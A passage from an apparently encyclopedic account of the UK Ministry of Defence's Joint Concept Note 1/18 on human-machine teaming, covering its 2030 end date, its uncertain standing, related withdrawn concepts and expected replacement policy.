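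The command concept has the most practical replacement for DCDC's condition about AGI, which is an end date. The concept covers only the period to about 2030, because changes in technology and in the operating environment over the next decade "will likely invalidate key assumptions made now". An end date is cruder than DCDC's condition but much easier to verify, since people still disagreed in late 2026 about whether AGI had arrived.

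### Whether the note is still in force

The note was never binding, and it is unclear whether the ministry still stands behind it. Its web page carried no withdrawal notice in May 2026, but the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre had last updated the page on 21 May 2018, three days after publication. The absence of a notice could mean that the ministry still approved of the note or that nobody had looked at the page for years.

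Most of the papers related to JCN 1/18 have been withdrawn or archived. The UK Ministry of Defence withdrew the note's parent concept, the *Future Force Concept*, in December 2023, explaining on the concept's web page that it was "no longer current". *Multi-Domain Integration* is now marked "archived" on every page because Britain adopted NATO's concept of multi-domain operations instead. *Future of Command and Control*, from the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), lasted until September 2025. The ministry has already restructured DCDC's successor, Defence Futures, as Defence Futures and Force Design.

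The best evidence that the ministry kept the note deliberately comes from September 2025, when it published its new command concept and withdrew the 2017 paper on the same subject, whose ideas it called valid but insufficient. The new concept lists the note among the publications beneath it, so somebody had reviewed the older concepts and chosen to keep citing this one. The endorsement is modest, because the note is one of fourteen related documents listed, and the listing includes no comment on the note's assumptions about AI.

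The command concept replaces only the paper on command. It has a section on teaming people with AI but, unlike the note, has little on robots in an urban assault, deception of image classifiers or the economics of cheap drones. It is also a different kind of document, a joint capability concept note. According to the ministry's page for *Developing Command and Control*, such notes should influence how forces operate as well as what they develop, and the Director of the Integrated Warfare Centre authorises them. None of the later documents covers everything in the note, which may be the main reason it is still available.

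In June 2026 the ministry promised a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI, a legal and ethical framework for using AI, and a prioritised plan for new doctrine. These are the most likely places for it to replace the note, or at least to decide whether teaming is still its default once machines are no longer limited to narrow tasks.
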